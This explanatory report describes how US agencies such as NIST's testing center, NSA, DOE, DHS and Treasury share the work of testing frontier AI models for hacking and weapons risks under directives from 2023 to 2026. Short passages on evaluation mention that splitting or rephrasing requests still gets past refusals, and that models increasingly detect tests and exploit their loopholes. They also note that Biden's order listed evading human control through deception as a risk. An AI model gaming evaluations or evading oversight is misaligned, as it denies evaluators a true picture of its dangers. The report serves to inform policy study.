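# How US federal agencies share responsibility for national-security risks from frontier AI models

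## Which federal agencies deal with frontier AI risks, and what can each of them do?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. Some of their abilities would help someone break into a hospital's network or make a chemical weapon, which the US government treats as a national-security risk. Several federal agencies share responsibility for this risk. The Commerce Department tests models, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) defends civilian networks, the Department of Energy (DOE) protects nuclear secrets, and health, intelligence, treasury and export-control officials each handle other parts of it. Presidents, more than Congress, have assigned these responsibilities, through orders and memoranda issued since 2023.

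### What a frontier model is, and how one could help an attacker

A general-purpose model is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, such as writing code, summarizing papers or operating a computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies can afford it. Development produces a set of "weights", the numbers that store what the model has learned. Some developers publish their weights. Nobody can then recall them, and users can remove the safeguards, which is one reason governments care so much about the weeks before a release.

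Hacking is the threat with the most evidence behind it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the steps of an attack as scouting the target, finding a weakness, building the attack, launching it, keeping access and doing the damage. A model can help with any of them. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. As of early 2026, AI was helping attackers mostly with the preparatory steps, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Models have improved a good deal since. A defender looking for holes to patch needs the same skill as an attacker, so a developer who blocks it hurts both.

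Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons differ in that knowledge is only part of what an attacker lacks, so evaluators ask about "uplift". FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains uplift as the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. A model gives a chemist no uplift by reciting a textbook, but it might give a novice a lot by working out why an experiment keeps failing.

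It is hard to measure how much AI models help novices make weapons, and the answer changes as models improve. In a 2025 laboratory study of virus work, novices got no clear benefit from AI help. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice on points where 2026 models do better. Making a working virus also takes hands-on skill and materials, but bad advice was one barrier, and it is shrinking. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers had already added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. For a nuclear bomb, the main obstacle is still getting fissile material, which an AI model cannot supply.

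### What a pre-deployment evaluation involves

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before public release. Testers often start with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks scored the same way for every model. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark in FedScoop's report, has 600 questions. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, but a high score is weak evidence that the model would help someone carry out a real task. So testers also use "red-teaming", in which experts act as attackers and try to get the model to do harmful work. To test hacking, they may have the model attack a mock network and see how far it gets. The slowest and most expensive method is an uplift study, which compares how people do on a task with and without the model.

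Testers need to test a model's safeguards separately from its capabilities. A model may be able to explain how to make a poison but refuse to do so, and the tester then tries to get around the refusal. According to Bengio and colleagues, rephrasing the request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces still works sometimes.

They also warn that models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Standard testing methods are still being developed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, sought comments through March 2026 on a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It is taking comments on a separate draft about measuring uplift until February 22, 2027.

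### Why the work is divided

Congress and past presidents built the agencies around particular threats and legal powers, decades before frontier AI models existed. DOE inherited the job of keeping the nuclear weapons program's secrets, and the National Security Agency (NSA) took on foreign codes and communications. Congress assembled DHS after the attacks of September 11, 2001. This division made sense when a nuclear secret, a virus and a computer intrusion came from different people. A frontier model puts them in one product. The same model can find a software flaw and answer a question about nerve agents, and a company that releases it releases all these capabilities at once.

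No single agency could easily do all the testing, because the people who can recognize a correct answer about a warhead don't work with the people who know about pathogens. The TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) therefore brings together evaluators from different agencies. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it began in November 2024 with members from the defense, energy, homeland-security and health departments, including ten national laboratories. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

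NIST's testing center leads the taskforce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since the fall of 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Other agencies are changing their vocabulary too. NASA has revised its explainer, *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), and cites an executive order of September 29, 2026 for the change.

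Much of the table's information on missions and expertise is based on *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. The last column lists the strongest power each agency holds by law or presidential directive, even if the agency has never used it on AI.

| Agency | Original mission | Expertise that bears on frontier models | Strongest legal power |
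|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, including CAISSI (Commerce) | Measurement and technical standards | Designing and running model evaluations | None over developers, who cooperate by voluntary agreement; its standards can bind federal agencies' computer systems |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (DHS) | Defense of civilian federal networks; security advice to critical infrastructure | Day-to-day cyber defense; knowledge of 16 infrastructure sectors | Binding directives to civilian federal agencies; no such orders to AI developers |
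| Rest of DHS | Counterterrorism, borders, disaster response | Threat assessment; detection of dangerous materials | Search and seizure at the border; none over a model's release |
| DOE, with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the national laboratories | Nuclear weapons, nonproliferation, energy research | Weapons science, supercomputers, classified test facilities | Control of nuclear-weapons information under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, even in private hands |
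| Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), including the National Institutes of Health | Public health and medical research | Pathogens, toxins, laboratory safety | Rules on who may hold listed pathogens and toxins; conditions on research grants; none over developers |
| NSA (defense department) | Foreign signals intelligence; protection of government secrets | One of the government's deepest groups of technical cyber staff | Binding directives for classified and military networks; none over developers |
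| Other intelligence agencies, including the CIA and FBI | Foreign intelligence; the FBI also investigates crimes | Adversaries' intentions and their own AI models | Intelligence collection; FBI criminal investigation; no say over a model's release |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (Commerce) | Control of exports with both civilian and military uses | Advanced chips and the foreign buyers who want them | Export licensing, with penalties, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
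| Treasury | Public finance; security of the banking sector | Financial infrastructure and its weak points | Sanctions on foreign persons and their assets; none over a US developer's release |

Expertise and power mostly belong to different agencies. CAISI evaluates models but cannot compel a company to hand one over. CISA can order a civilian department to fix its servers, but it has no such authority over the developer whose model found the vulnerability. BIS is the main exception, since a company that exports a controlled item without a license breaks the law. Its authority also applies inside the United States, where showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export. Horizon notes that the bureau's AI work had centered on chips and chipmaking equipment until June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular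 frontier model. Export controls are poorly suited to risks from American users at home, because Congress wrote export law to control who abroad gets a technology.

Which agencies lead also depends on which threat is in the news. Treasury had little to do with AI policy until April 2026, when the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and the Treasury Secretary called in the heads of the largest banks. Horizon expects different offices to take the lead if a model raises similar alarm about biological threats.

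### Measuring, judging, deciding and enforcing

Discussions of AI "testing" often conflate four jobs that can belong to four different offices. Suppose a new model completes 30 of 40 hacking exercises. The first job is measurement, which produces that score. The second is judging whether the score indicates danger, which depends on facts the exercises don't show, such as how many criminals could already do as much without the model and how fast defenders can patch. The third is deciding whether to do nothing, warn banks, delay the release, or release the model to selected customers first. The fourth is enforcing that decision if the developer disagrees, which requires legal power.

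For cars, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does nearly all of this. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI with cars, for which the agency runs crash tests, analyzes and publishes the data, and sets national standards. The agency can also order a recall.

Responsibility for testing frontier models, making policy and enforcing it is divided. Max Fenkell, head of policy at Scale AI, which built DualChem with CAISI, told FedScoop that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. A contractor can therefore do the measuring. CAISI does not do enforcement. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described its role in checking models in 2025, he said "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

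The most complete arrangement is for cyber risk, under Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Treasury, NSA and CISA share responsibility for building a classified benchmark, and the NSA Director decides which models pass its threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers choose whether to give the government early access, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but this targets users after a break-in. The threshold covers only hacking, so a model with alarming biological capabilities but mediocre hacking ability would fall below it.

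### Orders, memoranda and statutes

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. It can give an agency new powers over private companies, and it lasts until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. The Atomic Energy Act, for example, has remained in force through a dozen presidencies.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. A presidential memorandum does much the same thing and has the same legal force. In practice, they differ in how public they are. Orders are numbered and published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, while a national security memorandum can stay partly or wholly secret. Neither can give an agency a power that the Constitution or a statute has not already supplied. Executive Order 14409 includes the usual clauses stating that it does not change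 any department's legal authority and that it depends on money Congress has appropriated. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Treasury had made no specific budget request for the office it was supposed to set up under the order to coordinate work on software flaws.

A president can cancel a predecessor's executive orders and memoranda. President Biden issued his main order on AI, Executive Order 14110, on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. In June 2026, Trump also replaced Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI with his own. What officials build under a directive can outlast it, and NIST's testing center has continued through the change of president and two changes of name. But a company planning several years ahead has good reason to take an export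 statute more seriously than a voluntary framework that rests on an order.

### Why some tests need a classified room

The government classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret when its release would damage national security. To see it, a person needs a security clearance, granted after a background investigation, and a reason to know that particular information. People must work with it in approved rooms on approved computers. Information about nuclear weapons has a separate legal category, Restricted Data.

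This makes models harder to test, because evaluators have to know the right answer to grade a model's answer. If a model describes how to solve a problem in weapon design, only someone who knows the real solution can tell whether the description is useful, and that person isn't allowed to discuss it with colleagues who lack clearance. Even the questions can be sensitive, since a list of what evaluators check would show an adversary which steps matter. A hacking benchmark has a similar problem if it draws on flaws or techniques that the government wants to keep secret. Outside researchers also face legal risk. ASIS International quotes a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that people who study how AI could help with weapons, or publish the results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or treaties.

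CAISSI's mandate, published in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, and to work with the defense, energy, homeland-security and intelligence agencies on evaluation methods. Classified work goes to NSA or the three NNSA weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) because they already have cleared staff and approved computers. A developer whose staff have no clearances may learn that its model did something worrying in a classified test without learning exactly what, which makes the problem harder to fix.

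## How have presidential directives divided the work since 2023?

In October 2024, President Biden assigned specific agencies to test frontier models for risks involving hacking, nuclear and radiological weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. President Trump canceled those assignments in June 2026. The two AI directives he signed that month detail who handles hacking, but their published text doesn't mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Agencies can still test for those threats if they have the money and developers cooperate, but the Energy Department is no longer under a public instruction to test models for nuclear risks by a set date and report the results to the president.

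### Company reports and a first study of weapons risk, 2023

Much of Biden's Executive Order 14110 dealt with subjects such as civil rights, jobs and the government's own use of AI, but its main security provisions covered "dual-use foundation models". According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023), this meant broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

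The strongest provision was a reporting rule. Biden told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supplies for national defense, to require reports from any company that was developing such a model or showed an intent to. Commerce had 90 days. Companies would have to report:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers
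- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- how the model did in red-team tests, and what the company had done to reduce the dangers

NIST had to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they ran for certain dangers, including a model's ability to replicate itself, find and exploit software flaws, or help non-state groups seeking biological weapons.

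Nobody knows exactly what a model can do before training it, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for capability. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report computing clusters with fast internal networks and a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, and the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. Real training runs take longer because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum.

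These numbers measure the size of a training run, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be. The rule also required only disclosure, so it did not prevent a company from releasing a model immediately after reporting an alarming test result.

A companion provision directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks.

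Biden divided the remaining security tasks among several departments. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines on red-teaming and to begin work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. DOE also had 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools, which had to cover biological and chemical threats as well as nuclear ones. So two departments were developing biological tests from the beginning, although NIST had to coordinate its guidelines with DOE and DHS.

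DHS got the task closest to making policy. It had 180 days to consult DOE and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and study how AI could help someone make CBRN weapons. It then had to report to the president on which types of model posed a risk and recommend how to regulate or oversee them. The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

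OSTP's main task was to write a framework, within 180 days, for screening orders of custom-made DNA. Commercial suppliers who sell this DNA to laboratories can check whether the requested sequence belongs to something dangerous and whether the customer is legitimate. Agencies that fund life-sciences research would then make buying from suppliers who follow the framework a condition of their grants. NIST would develop the technical specifications, and DHS would stress-test the screening. HHS had a consulting role and, as a major funder of medical research, would have to apply the grant condition. This approach is attractive because it works no matter which AI model the customer used, or whether they used one at all.

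For cyber risk, the order mostly concerned defense. Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had to assess how AI might make their sectors more vulnerable and send DHS the results every year. Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for financial institutions. The Defense Department and DHS each had to run a pilot project using AI to find and fix flaws in government software. Defense covered national security systems (the classified, military and intelligence networks), and DHS covered the rest. Companies would test whether their new commercial models were good at hacking and report the results to Commerce, and the order gave no agency the job of running those tests itself.

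Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The deadlines for most of the one-off tasks had already passed, so the rescission mainly ended the continuing duty to report. The Defense Production Act is still law, and a later president could try to use it in the same way.

### A tester for each threat, 2024

Biden first spelled out which agency should test for which threat in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), signed on October 24, 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), the AI Safety Institute, NIST's testing center, became the primary point of contact for private developers. It also led voluntary, unclassified testing before release, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own. DOE led on nuclear risk.

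The classified work went elsewhere:

- **Cyber.** NSA had 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of whether models could help with offensive hacking. It would do this through its AI Security Center.
- **Nuclear and radiological.** DOE, mainly through NNSA, had 120 days to seek to develop a similar capability, with facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests and use Restricted Data.
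- **Chemical and biological.** DOE, DHS and the institute had 210 days to write a roadmap for future classified tests. DOE had 270 days to set up a pilot project with suitable facilities, and DHS would help interpret the results.

The nuclear instructions were the most demanding. DOE had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it at a suitable classification level. It had to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after modifications that might improve its performance, since an attacker could make them too. Once a year it had to send the president its findings and recommend any corrective action, including any steps the Atomic Energy Act required to protect nuclear secrets.

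Chemical and biological testing was much further behind. NSM-25 called for only a roadmap, and left the three agencies to decide how many classified tests to run and which to prioritize. They also had to make sure that nobody mistook the tests for weapons development. This is difficult because treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright, and a government that tests how well a model can design them may seem to want such weapons.

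HHS had no part in testing models, despite its expertise in pathogens. Biden assigned it and other agencies to support screening tools and other AI uses in biosecurity, and to help develop voluntary standards for publishing biological models and data.

If a company finished a new model while this system was fully running, it would call the institute, its single point of contact. The institute would arrange access and run unclassified tests, and NSA and NNSA would test for hacking and nuclear risk in their own facilities. Every agency that tested a model had to share its results with the institute within 30 days, subject to protections for classified information. If any test showed that the model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the company and pass on recommendations.

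All of this depended on companies agreeing to take part. NSM-25 instructed the institute to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, "subject to private sector cooperation". It created no penalty for developers who declined, and the institute could only recommend changes.

Biden also separated two kinds of testing. The institute would test whether commercial models could endanger the public. Agencies had to evaluate models for their own national-security uses, and the institute was not responsible for those evaluations. A model might be safe to sell but too unreliable for an intelligence analyst, or the reverse.

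NSM-25 set up an AI National Security Coordination Group, made up of the chief AI officers of eleven agencies and offices, with the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as co-chairs. Commerce's institute was the lead tester, but Commerce was not on the list, probably because the group dealt with AI on the government's own national security systems. Officers from other agencies could join if their agency belonged to the committee that oversees those systems.

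The timing was a bigger problem. The American Institute of Physics pointed out that most of the deadlines would arrive after Biden left office. All the testing deadlines did. NSA and DOE had until February 21, 2025, a month into Trump's term, to develop their testing capabilities, and the chemical and biological roadmap was due on May 22. Trump canceled Executive Order 14110 on his first day but left NSM-25 in place for another sixteen months, even though several of its definitions relied on the canceled order. Biden's division of testing was therefore formally in force mostly under Trump, who had rejected the policy behind it.

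### Recommendations without deadlines, 2025

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan criticized Executive Order 14110 for having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", but it kept NIST's center, by then called CAISI, at the head of frontier-model testing. It recommends that CAISI lead evaluations for national-security risks in partnership with developers and "other agencies with relevant expertise" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). These risks include cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and the plan adds explosives.

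The plan was less detailed than NSM-25. It is a list of "recommended policy actions", and its testing items have no deadlines and don't name the agencies that should help CAISI. NSM-25 had reserved nuclear risk for DOE, while the plan put CAISI in the lead for all risks. An official could reconcile the two by treating DOE as one of the agencies with relevant expertise, and NSM-25, as a formal presidential directive, presumably took precedence wherever they conflicted.

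The plan also called for CAISI to evaluate foreign adversaries' AI systems for security holes, hidden backdoors and foreign influence, a job that Biden had not emphasized. Under the plan, CAISI would host meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare their evaluation methods.

On biosecurity, the administration's Action Plan went further than Biden's order by calling for an enforcement mechanism. Both tied federal research funding to the use of screened DNA, but Biden's order let agencies accept a supplier's attestation that it followed the rules. The Action Plan also directed OSTP to convene government and industry to develop a way for DNA suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Without some such system, a customer turned away by one company can try another, or split a dangerous order among several companies so that no single piece looks alarming.

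In mid-2025, DHS was to lead a new AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which would spread warnings about AI-related security threats among infrastructure operators. DHS would work with CAISI, then the main agency for testing, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Within a year, Trump had given other agencies new jobs in both testing and warning about AI and cyber threats.

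### The cyber order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, is almost entirely about hacking. Its first part, on defense, gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance to speed up the protection of civilian federal networks. These were also meant to help agencies, local authorities and small infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

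Treasury had the same 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators, after consulting the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA. If ten companies use AI to scan the same software, they may all report the same flaws to the same overworked programmer. The clearinghouse would coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which patches should come first.

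Section 3 deals with testing. According to the Federal Register text, Treasury, NSA and CISA "shall" develop a classified benchmarking process and design a voluntary framework for developers, "in consultation with" the White House Chief of Staff (acting through the National Cyber Director), the president's science and technology adviser, and Commerce (acting through NIST). Consulted agencies can give their views, but the three lead agencies don't have to follow them. NIST's center had been the lead tester for unclassified cyber risk and the developers' main contact, but this order makes NIST an adviser and does not name the center. DOE and HHS have no task, though the three lead agencies may coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate".

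The three agencies share both jobs, and the order does not name a leader, though it lists Treasury first. The Congressional Research Service made its own list of tasks, with the lead agency first in each entry. It put NSA first for the benchmark and Treasury first for a framework through which companies disclose their models. It also told Congress that the appropriate roles for technical work such as the benchmark were still unclear.

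Designation is simpler because the NSA Director makes that decision. The Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and, as appropriate, other representatives of the Department of War (the 2026 directives' name for the Department of Defense). NIST and Treasury are not on this list, so Treasury, which helps build the benchmark, has no guaranteed say in how the Director applies it.

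The sentence that gives the Director this power is badly drafted. It refers to "such a determination" after a clause about determining "the threshold", so the phrase could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a set of comments from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien read it to mean that the three agencies set the threshold and the Director then decides which models are over it. That is the most natural way to run the process, but letting the Director set the threshold would give NSA considerably more control.

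The framework would let developers ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The three agencies had 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to design the framework, and the administration adopted one in August.

Under the order, the government's access lasts "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. People often mistakenly describe this as 30 days before public release, which may come much later. If a company intended to give a model to selected banks on September 1 and to everyone on October 1, the government's access would begin no earlier than August 2. Because thirty days is a maximum, a developer who offered three days would be within the wording, though the agencies might reasonably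 object that three days is too short to be useful.

Theo Bearman, a researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, warned that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time that companies gave them. Bearman wanted the framework to make clear what companies should do about the findings before releasing a model more widely. The order gives officials access to the model but has no provision for what happens if they find problems.

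O'Brien raised a separate gap involving internal models, since companies usually use their most capable models internally first and never release some of them to the public. The order refers to models "under development", so a developer could volunteer an internal model. But the access period counts back from a planned release to partners, and an internal model may have no such release planned.

Under the order, nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what Treasury, NSA and CISA can build under that section, but it doesn't cancel powers that other agencies already hold by statute. The disclaimer did not stop Commerce from using export controls to restrict a frontier model ten days later.

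### The national-security memorandum three days later

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. Executive Order 14409 deals with what a powerful model could do to American computer networks, while NSPM-11 is mainly about getting powerful models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly and making sure the models work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists fifteen addressees, including the secretaries of State, the Treasury, War, Energy and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence, but not the secretaries of Commerce or Health and Human Services.

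The Director of National Intelligence has many tasks. The one most directly related to frontier-model risk is to prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens US security. The Director must also help speed up the purchase of advanced models from several vendors, set up exchanges of data and models between agencies, and train staff.

NSA's tasks overlap with these. NSA, the secretaries of War and Energy, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect the companies' technology. One danger is "distillation", in which a rival cheaply copies many of a better model's abilities by training a model on its answers. The partnerships could include sharing intelligence about threats, vetting employees, protecting data centers and running joint red-team exercises. NSA must also work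 with the Director of National Intelligence on standard methods for testing AI systems and help write a joint strategy for managing AI risks across the national-security agencies.

DOE takes part in the company partnerships, the data exchanges and the planning of new computing facilities, which should include a range for testing AI in national-security work. It must also use the Genesis Mission, its program for applying AI to science, to develop AI for national-security purposes. DOE previously had a specific duty to test frontier models for nuclear risk within 30 days. The published text gives it a role in building and protecting AI but does not mention checking whether a model could help someone build a bomb.

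Nothing in NSPM-11's wording prevents the red-team exercises or the standard testing methods from covering weapons risks. But it defines its testing terms around whether a system performs as required, holds up in unusual conditions and stays under control, which are things a buyer would want to know about a product. An agency might establish that a model is extremely reliable without learning whether it can explain how to make nerve gas.

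The government's leverage under NSPM-11 comes from its contracts, so it doesn't extend to developers that don't sell to the government. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of these policies is that no vendor may be able to switch off or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's approval. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year for reasons that include testing arrangements, so an agency could keep evaluating a company's models after it had otherwise stopped buying from that company.

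In separate assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations, published in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials disagreed about how much NSPM-11 had changed. Vinh Nguyen, formerly NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argued that Biden had sent frontier-model testing through NIST and that Trump was bringing it inside the national-security agencies. Setting aside the rhetoric, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change in the policies that affect those agencies.

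Horowitz has the stronger argument about models the government itself uses. NSM-25 had already left those evaluations to the agencies that wanted to use the models, so NSPM-11 did not take them from NIST. Nguyen is right that NIST lost a formal role, but no equivalent role replaced it. NSPM-11 dropped Biden's tests for danger to the public, and the in-house testing that remains is mostly agencies evaluating models for their own use.

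Under NSM-25, NSA's AI Security Center was responsible for classified hacking tests. NSPM-11 names the center once, as the channel for NSA's share of the company partnerships, which three other officials must also form. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) therefore overstates the center's role in describing it as the formal center of AI defense for the national-security agencies. Executive Order 14409 is stronger evidence of NSA's rise, because it gives the agency's Director the power to designate models.

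NSPM-11 also "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", without listing that guidance. The published text of NSPM-11 has no equivalent of NSM-25's single point of contact for developers, duty to share test results with NIST's center, 30-day deadline for DOE, or annual reports to the president. Agencies may still share results out of habit or under their own agreements, but NSM-25 no longer requires them to. A White House task force created in October 2026 has since taken up coordination.

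### Whether NSPM-12 moved anything

A week later, on June 12, Trump signed another memorandum involving some of the same agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) covers the cybersecurity of national security systems. It gives no agency a role in testing frontier models, and its only link to AI policy is an instruction to coordinate a report on cloud computing with NSPM-11's plan for computing facilities.

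The presidential directive changes NSA's power over other agencies' networks. The NSA Director remains the "National Manager" for national security systems and can issue emergency directives in response to serious threats. Longer-lasting directives will come from the Committee on National Security Systems. NSA has one of the committee's four seats, alongside the Department of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office, and a member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. The committee had 90 days to decide which of NSA's existing operational directives to take over, after which NSA would withdraw its own versions.

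Commerce and HHS receive this memorandum because both run systems that it covers, and Commerce may recommend an adviser to the committee. NIST's security standards remain the minimum for these systems unless the committee decides otherwise. So the White House had no general objection to involving either department in national-security work, although it left both out of the memorandum on AI.

### Threat by threat, before and after

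The table shows which agency was responsible for testing under NSM-25 and under the published text of the two June 2026 directives on AI. NSPM-12 changes none of the entries.

| Threat | NSM-25 (October 2024) | EO 14409 and NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Unclassified tests: NIST's testing center. Classified tests: NSA | Classified benchmark: Treasury, NSA and CISA, with NIST as an adviser. Designation of covered models: NSA Director |
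| Nuclear | DOE, mainly through NNSA, for classified and unclassified tests | No agency named |
| Chemical | Unclassified tests: NIST's testing center. Classified tests: DOE, DHS and NIST's center to plan them; DOE to run a pilot | No agency named |
| Biological | Unclassified tests: NIST's testing center. Classified tests: DOE, DHS and NIST's center to plan them; DOE to run a pilot | No agency named |

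The 2026 arrangement for cyber risk is more developed than the one it replaced. NSM-25 directed NSA to test models for hacking capabilities but gave no method for deciding when a model was dangerous enough to need special handling. Executive Order 14409 requires a threshold, makes one official responsible for the designation, and links that designation to early access for defenders. It also involves Treasury and CISA, which work with banks and utilities that would have to patch their systems quickly.

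In the other three rows, "no agency named" refers only to these directives. The 2025 Action Plan still recommends that NIST's center lead evaluations for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and neither June directive withdraws it. NSPM-11 also leaves every department's statutory powers intact, including those of DOE over nuclear-weapons information and HHS over dangerous pathogens. But DOE no longer has a published presidential order to test frontier models for nuclear risk, and no agency has one to finish the classified chemical and biological tests that were still at the planning stage in 2024.

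There is a reasonable argument for starting with hacking, because it was the threat with the strongest evidence, a new model had just shown what was possible, and officials had only 60 days to produce something. A benchmark that also covered pathogens and nuclear weapons would have needed more agencies and almost certainly more time. In comments collected by Rosen and O'Brien, Bearman called the focus on cyber understandable but wanted designation to also consider CBRN capabilities and models' ability to speed up AI research. Otherwise, Bearman argued, the government might not recognize a different kind of danger before it arrived.

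The designation also affects which models enter the order's early-access process. A model below the hacking threshold is excluded, however good it is at virology, although its developer can still share it with NIST's center under a voluntary agreement. If biological capability and hacking ability keep rising together in the same models, the cyber threshold will incidentally cover many of the biologically dangerous ones, but a specialized biology model could stay below it indefinitely.

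### What the classified annex could change

Under NSPM-11, a classified annex was due within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. Public sources do not show whether the White House issued it on time or at all. The published text describes the annex's subject only as "sensitive national security issues".

The annex could fill every gap in the table. It might direct NNSA to keep testing models for nuclear risk, put DOE or DHS in charge of classified biological tests, or assign work to HHS and Commerce, though the main memorandum is addressed to neither. It might equally cover other subjects, such as offensive cyber operations or intelligence about Chinese laboratories. Outsiders can't tell which, so omissions from the published text are poor evidence that the government has dropped these threats.

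NSM-25 offers some guidance because it also had a classified annex. The Biden White House said that annex covered matters such as countering adversaries' use of AI, and it put the testing assignments in the public part. Disclosing that NNSA tests models for nuclear risk reveals very little, since the agency's responsibility for nuclear warheads is well known. The sensitive information is in the test questions and the models' answers. If the Trump administration moved the assignments into a classified annex, it was keeping secret something its predecessor had published without apparent harm.

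Secrecy about assignments also causes practical problems. A developer worried about a model's chemistry skills can't look up whom to call in a classified annex if it has no cleared staff. Members of Congress may be able to read the annex but can't discuss it at a public hearing. People outside government can't check whether it sets deadlines, provides money, or requires agencies to share their findings with each other.

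## What does NIST's AI testing center do, and how do other agencies take part?

NIST's testing center evaluates whether frontier models could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. American developers give it access voluntarily, and experts from other agencies can join the tests. The center can't demand access to a model or block its release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Since then it has lost a director and stopped publishing its reports on models, and some of its officials have been reporting informally to the White House.

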